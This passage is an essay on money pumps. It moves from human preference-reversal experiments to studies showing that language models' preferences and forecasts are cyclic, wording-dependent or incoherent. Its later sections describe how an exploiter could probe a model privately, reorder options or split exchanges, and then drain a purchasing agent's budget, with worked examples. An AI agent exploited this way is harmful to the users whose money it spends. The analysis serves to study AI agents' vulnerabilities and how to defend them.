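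But the grocery records already exist, whereas an exploiter who meets a stranger has to ask about her preferences. Suppose a collector ranks 100 stamps in order, except that she prefers the one she ranks 60th to the one she ranks 20th. Those two stamps form a cycle with any of the 39 ranked between them. To find a cycle, the exploiter has to ask about that pair. If he doesn't know where to look, he will on average go through half of the 4,950 pairs to reach it. At ten seconds a question, that takes nearly seven hours, for a pump that might bring in a cent or two a round.

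If an agent's preferences among stamps were random, any three stamps would have a one in four chance of forming a cycle, and an exploiter would probably find one within a minute or two. An agent with only a slight inconsistency is protected in two ways, because the exploiter can't take much and may well spend more on the search than he would get back. The second protection disappears if many people share the same inconsistency, since he then has to find it only once.

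### A flaw that many people share

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. In one such pair, each bet is worth about $3.85 on average. The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. *Preference Reversal*, a review of the research by Braga (2003), reports that in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real payoffs, 32 per cent of responses showed this pattern and only 5 per cent showed the opposite one.

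Suppose a woman chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. An exploiter can sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3. This leaves her $2 poorer and with no bet.

This isn't necessarily a cycle like Mr. S.'s. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices they had stated. Only 10 per cent of the reversals the researchers could analyse this way were cycles of choices. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, since they chose the cash over it despite having priced it higher. These people's preferences depend on how they are asked. An exploiter can use either flaw, so long as he can hold people to their stated prices.

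In most of these experiments nobody runs a money pump, and reversing costs people very little. The economist Glenn Harrison calculated that the average cost in one of them was 0.64 cents a decision, or about 12 cents if that decision was the one played for real. He argued that people had no reason to take more care. Braga objects that the true cost depends on what the bets are worth to people, which nobody can observe, and could easily be four times as high. Harrison also changed the procedure, which doubled the expected cost of a given mistake, but the rate of reversals stayed about the same, perhaps because people don't notice the cost until someone makes them pay it.

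### Taking the money in a laboratory

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, did make them pay. Their subjects chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve bets, then repeated both tasks. The experimenters told subjects that they could make any trade with them that matched the subjects' answers, but didn't mention a pump. After each run, they put some subjects through one real round of trading, like the one above, for every pair on which those subjects had reversed. The others did the same tasks without the pump.

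| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average size, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The size of a reversal is the gap between the two prices, which is also the amount lost in one round of the pump. Multiplying the number of reversals by their size gives a rough estimate of how much an exploiter could get from each person. This estimate fell from about $7.90 to $2.80, or by 64 per cent, for those who went through the pump. It fell from about $9.10 to $5.70, or by 37 per cent, for the others, although nobody had taken anything from them, so practice alone explains part of the improvement. The pumped group also began with more reversals and ended with about as many as the other group, so some of its larger drop in number may be chance. After one round of losses, people still reversed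 on more than a quarter of the pairs.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, showed 83 people one pair of bets at a time and asked them to choose a bet and give a fair price for each. Anyone who reversed went through the pump with real money and then answered again about the same pair, until they stopped reversing. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Everyone then moved on to a second pair, and later a third.

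| People who reversed | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped on an earlier pair | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |
| Pumped on an earlier pair | – | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |

On the second pair, 17 per cent of the people who had already lost money reversed, compared with 20 per cent of those who hadn't. This comparison understates what the people who had lost money learned, since they were the ones prone to reverse in the first place. By the third pair, only one of the 40 people who had ever been pumped reversed again.

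The subjects in this experiment never played the bets. They could lose money only to the pump, and they could avoid that by giving any consistent answers, whether or not those answers reflected what they wanted. The study shows that people can learn very quickly to avoid a pump when the loss follows within minutes and its cause is obvious, but Braga concludes that it doesn't show that markets in general would cure reversals.

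### Whether the lesson carries over

Later experiments tested whether people apply the lesson elsewhere. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, summarize two of them. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people who had been through a pump also reversed their preferences less on hypothetical gambles whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, found similar effects when they taught people about pumps with made-up examples, without taking any money from them.

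People mostly became consistent by lowering their price for the long shot, though keeping the price and choosing the long shot would have protected them equally well. Grace worries that an agent might resolve a contradiction in either direction, but here most people changed the same answer, the one Tversky and his colleagues had identified as the usual source of the contradiction. They may only have learned that naming a high price is dangerous, however. After a pump, Cherry and Shogren's subjects also put lower values on other unlikely prizes, in tasks where they hadn't contradicted themselves.

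Systematic preference reversals may disappear even without losses to an exploiter. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had groups of five people bid to sell the same bet five times in a row. The lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price, and the others played it. People's choices conflicted with their first bids in 29 of 60 cases, nearly all of the usual kind. Their choices conflicted with their fifth bids in 18 cases, split almost evenly between the two kinds, as one would expect from random mistakes.

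Loomes and colleagues suspect that these bidders were partly copying the market. The price in the auction is the second-lowest bid, so bidders who move towards it usually bid less next time. Bids for the long shot vary much more than bids for the safe bet, so copying lowers the long-shot bids more. Reversals then disappear without anyone learning what the bets are worth to them. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets that controlled for this, the gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but their preference reversals did not.

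They also explain why a market might correct so little. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to you and you ask for $6. If the market price is $3, you keep the bet, as you would have at an asking price of $4. If it is $7, you sell either way. Your mistake costs you something only when the price falls between $4 and $6, and otherwise you get no sign of it. So even if every costly error were corrected, many people's valuations would still be wrong, particularly those only slightly wrong.

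Some evidence points the other way. In a field experiment with more than 800 subjects, the economists John List and Daniel Millimet found that market experience made people's choices more consistent. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalyzed existing laboratory data and found that, where people had a financial reason to state their true prices, a model of stable preferences plus random error fitted the results as well as any model could. If they are right, many of the people who lost money in these experiments had stable preferences but made errors in reporting them.

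People have few chances in ordinary life to learn from being money-pumped. Professional traders look for inconsistent prices, but this affects the rest of us only through the prices we pay. Loomes and colleagues think that open money pumping happens mainly in confidence tricks, and that a simple habit, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, probably protects people from those.

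## Whether language models' preferences are inconsistent enough to exploit

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had large language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to the choices. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar 2026), the choices were transitive, stayed much the same when the researchers repeated the questions, and were more coherent in larger models.

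This matters for an argument that Thornley attacks, which is that capable AI systems will be coherent because incoherence leads to losses. If today's models are inconsistent, we can try to measure those losses. Models are also easier to study than Mr. S., because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers. Here, a model's preferences are just patterns in its choices, whether or not it wants anything.

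### A ranking the models don't work for

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven models. The outcomes were policy proposals and numbers of lives saved among people of different religions or countries, or among different animal species. They gave each outcome a score and treated every choice as a comparison of two scores with random noise added. Scores fitted to some of a model's choices were then used to predict its other choices. The mean accuracy was 94.4 per cent, and it was never below 88.9 per cent.

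They then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. If its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to try hard, their work won 76.8 per cent of the time, so they hadn't already been doing their best.

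These models put no extra effort into getting the outcomes they preferred. If they also wouldn't pay more for those outcomes, their preferences may be coherent but too weak to exploit. But Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did affect their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Accepting or refusing a trade is probably more like giving advice than like writing a better essay.

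### Slips and circles

Random errors alone can make a model exploitable if the exploiter can keep repeating his offers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model prefers A to B but doesn't always answer accordingly. When it has A, it agrees to pay $1 to swap for B 30% of the time, and when it has B, it agrees to pay $1 to swap back 70% of the time. The exploiter needs 3.3 offers on average to sell it B and 1.4 to sell it A again, so he makes $2 from about five offers. The model's owner could prevent this by having the model answer each question several times and go with the majority, or by keeping a record of the offers it has refused.

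A stable cycle is harder to fix than a random error because asking again gives the same answers. To tell the two apart, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, the condition requires it to pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time, the larger of the two figures. Any single ranking with random noise satisfies this condition, because the gap between A and C is larger than either of the other gaps, so noise should reverse that choice least often.

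Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) every pair from lists of 50 items. The models said which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, their answers departed too far from a single ranking for noise to explain. The departures remained significant for every model and task when the researchers held the wording and order of the questions fixed.

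A model can violate the condition without its preferences forming a cycle. If the model above picked A over C only 55 per cent of the time, it would break the condition but would still usually pick A over B, B over C and A over C. An exploiter who wants a stable cycle needs it to pick C over A more than half the time. Some models do show such cycles. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to let the car hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

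Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several consistent rankings and switch between them from one answer to the next. This would make it like the committee whose votes ran in a circle. If a model used each of that committee's three rankings a third of the time, it would accept each swap around the cycle two times in three, and an exploiter would complete a round in four or five offers on average. But switching can't explain every violation. On three of the four tasks, the best fit for Google's Gemma 3 12B used only one ranking, yet the model's choices still violated the condition.

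Cycles also appear in moral judgments. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using twelve sets of short scenarios for each model. In 36 of the 60 cases, a single ranking matched the model's majority choice on every pair. In the other 24, some of the majority choices formed a cycle. Only eight of the 36 rankings were decisive, meaning that the model followed them in at least nine in ten choices on every pair. Many of these preferences are therefore slight, with the model choosing almost at random, and it is unclear whether it would pay anything to act on them.

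The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, with cruelty to people at or near the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of them, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Averaging can also create cycles, as it does with the committee. So a good fit to pooled answers, like the one Mazeika and colleagues found, is weak evidence about whether an exploiter could find a cycle in the particular answers he gets.

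### Offers that depend on how someone words them

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they nearly always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects. But how much a model favoured an investment could change when the investment was moved to a different position in the list, or when a third investment was added that was plainly worse than one of the others. The strength of the models' preferences therefore varied, though their order was fairly stable. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the inconsistency only shows up when a model is nearly indifferent.

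That is true of the model's choices, but an exploiter who can set prices may not need the model to be nearly indifferent. Suppose a model has A, which it values at $1 more than B, and being listed first makes either option worth $2 more to it. The exploiter lists B first, so that B looks $1 better, and charges nearly $1 for the swap. Then he lists A first, so that A looks $3 better, and charges nearly $3 to swap back. He makes almost $4 a round, twice the value of being listed first. If the model valued A at $10 more than B, he could pay it just over $8 to take B and then charge it nearly $12 to take A back, again making almost $4. This assumes that being listed first is worth the same amount to the model each time. The model's owner can prevent this kind of exploitation by showing the model every pair in both orders and averaging its answers.

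Sellers usually write the product pages that AI shoppers read, so they control the wording. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on such shoppers, describes earlier experiments in which changing prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages caused large, predictable shifts in choice. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles that older commercial models endorsed with their choices in specific situations, and found that a minor change to a question often reversed the choice. Order also matters in moral questions. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two options in each pair, they got a different ranking or a different violation in 26 of 30 cases.

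### Prices that disagree

Economists can also compare a model's separate valuations of two things with its answers about exchanging them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, did this with six models, which answered on behalf of a user with stated tastes. In one question, the models estimated the most the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In another, they saw two priced offers and estimated how much the price of one would have to change for the user to find them equally good. If the answers are consistent and the user would pay $60 more for one room than for another with the same listed price, the second answer should also be $60.

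The researchers asked every question 15 times, each time in a fresh session, and averaged the answers. They then estimated the item values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The table shows the typical remaining error, as a share of the listed price, and how the two kinds of answer compared on 48 pairs of offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Pairs with a significant mismatch | Pairs where the preferred offer changed |
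|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

Qwen has the fewest statistically significant mismatches but the largest error on hotels. Its answers probably vary more, which makes it harder to rule out chance for any one mismatch.

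An exploiter can turn such a mismatch into a money pump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a booking assistant says its user would pay up to $200 for a standard room and up to $260 for a room with a view, but also says the user would pay $100 to upgrade. The exploiter sells the assistant the standard room for $200, sells it the upgrade for $100, and buys back the room with a view for $260, leaving the user $40 poorer and without a room.

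If the assistant had said that the upgrade was worth only $20, the exploiter would reverse the trades. He would sell it the room with a view for $260, pay it $20 to move to the standard room, and buy the standard room back for $200, again making $40. In either direction, the most he can take in a round is the difference between the $60 gap in room prices and the payment for the exchange.

The pump assumes that the assistant will sell a room for the most it would have paid, and many people ask for more than that. But a hotel could exploit the mismatch without buying anything back. It could sell the standard room and then the upgrade, so that the user pays $300 for a room the assistant wouldn't have booked for more than $260. This isn't a full pump, and a rival hotel with a similar room for $250 could prevent it, but it would look like ordinary selling.

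Splitting an exchange into smaller steps may make a model's answers less consistent. Ford and colleagues compared each model's answer about a direct exchange with the sum of its answers along a chain of smaller exchanges linking the same two offers. On the four chains they tested, every model's average error was larger with eight or sixteen steps than with two. The errors didn't grow steadily with the number of steps, and four chains are too few to establish a rule.

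### Bets against a model's forecasts

The closest thing to a direct measurement of exploitability concerns beliefs. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in each of several overlapping ranges. They then calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against those probabilities, per dollar of total stake (what the bets pay out if they win).

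In one case, a model gave a 40 per cent chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33 per cent for the range next to it, and 81.67 per cent for the two together. An exploiter could use these probabilities as prices, buying a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and selling one on the combined range, with each ticket paying a third of a dollar if the return falls in its range. He pays 26.11 cents and receives 27.22, and the payouts cancel out whatever the stock does, so he makes 1.11 cents. The smallest correction that would make the probabilities consistent is also 1.11, in percentage points, applied to each of the three.

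The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents on the dollar for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody placed the bets, and the models' probabilities weren't prices anyone could trade at.

Noise explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, because 95 per cent of its answers were identical all five times the researchers asked. The question's wording matters much more. When they added remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention of a phone battery at 70 per cent, most of these made the probabilities less consistent, in some cases about ten times less. When they asked all fourteen questions about a stock at once, the inconsistency almost vanished.

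### Whether anyone has run the pump

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed both Dutch books and money pumps from models' inconsistent answers. Andrews describes this only briefly and doesn't say whether a model actually made the trades. Nobody seems to have published a version of Berg and colleagues' experiment in which an exploiter takes a language-model agent's budget one trade at a time. Such an experiment would need real stakes, repeated offers and a model that doesn't notice it is being exploited.

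The studies so far use hypothetical stakes, so the models have nothing to lose. In practice, the loss would fall on the person whose money the model is spending, and that person would have a reason to fix the problem.

Repeated offers could be easier to arrange with models than with people. Questioning a stranger may cost an exploiter more than he can win. But he can pay to use the same model that a company's purchasing agent runs on, search privately for inconsistencies in its preferences, and approach the agent only once he has found one. He may be able to exploit the same inconsistency in every other agent that runs on that model, unless their instructions change the answers.

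The hardest condition to meet may be that the model doesn't notice. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that models are bound to be exploitable because they choose the likeliest words rather than the best action. Suppose a model thinks A has a 40 per cent chance of being true, B has a 40 per cent chance, and there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one of them is true. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm that at least one of them is true. Goldstein argues that the same process makes preferences cyclic. His argument relies on the model being uncertain about which option is better, so it doesn't conflict with the near-perfect transitivity Buchanan and Foster found in models' investment choices, where the models may have been sure.

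Goldstein adds that a model may escape the problem within a single conversation, because it can see its earlier answers. Gu and colleagues noticed that models often try to stay consistent with what they have already said in a chat, so they started a new session for each question. An exploiter would also want new sessions, and the best target would be an agent that keeps its purchases and bank account between sessions but forgets earlier prices. An agent that read even a simple log of its past trades before buying or selling would be much harder to exploit.

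*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes an experiment that counts the cycles in a model's choices among resources, then shows the model one of them and asks whether it wants to change its preferences to remove it. This tests Grace's idea that agents will reform themselves, although a model could say yes without changing.

### Whether more capable models are more consistent

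Ajayi and colleagues tested the claim that larger models are more coherent. They took 100 statements from the Mazeika study and wrote seven versions of each, with each version offering more than the last of whatever made the outcome desirable. A model then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. If its values are coherent, improving a statement should never make the model choose it less often. The table shows how often this held for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

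| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size did better when they reasoned before answering, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The middle model was the most consistent in both columns. The test is strict because each comparison used 20 trials and a dip of one trial is enough to fail. Many of these failures would therefore be worthless to an exploiter.

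The other studies had mixed results. Among the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more accurate forecasters also tended to be more consistent. But GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was more consistent than all the others, including newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the hotel study, the two kinds of answer from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 disagreed significantly on more than three quarters of the pairs, even though these models made smaller errors on apartments and hotels than the three open-weight models did.

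I think capable models make fewer slips, especially when they reason first, but their answers still depend on the form of the question. Simple tests miss this dependence. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, scored above 0.997 on average on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 means no waste. It did better than people in comparable experiments, but it only had to divide budgets between two goods.

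Training can make a model's preferences more or less consistent. According to Andrews, Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its probabilities less exploitable, although they didn't directly reward consistency. Yudkowsky had this kind of outside pressure towards coherence in mind. But *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 were mostly transitive, with violations only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

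Training is unlikely to remove every inconsistency. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) points out that full coherence across logically connected claims is NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee it without the time required exploding as the number of claims grows. Any real agent, human or machine, can therefore be coherent only up to a point. To exploit the inconsistencies beyond that point, someone would have to do calculations that the model couldn't do, and the gain may be less than the cost of the computing time.
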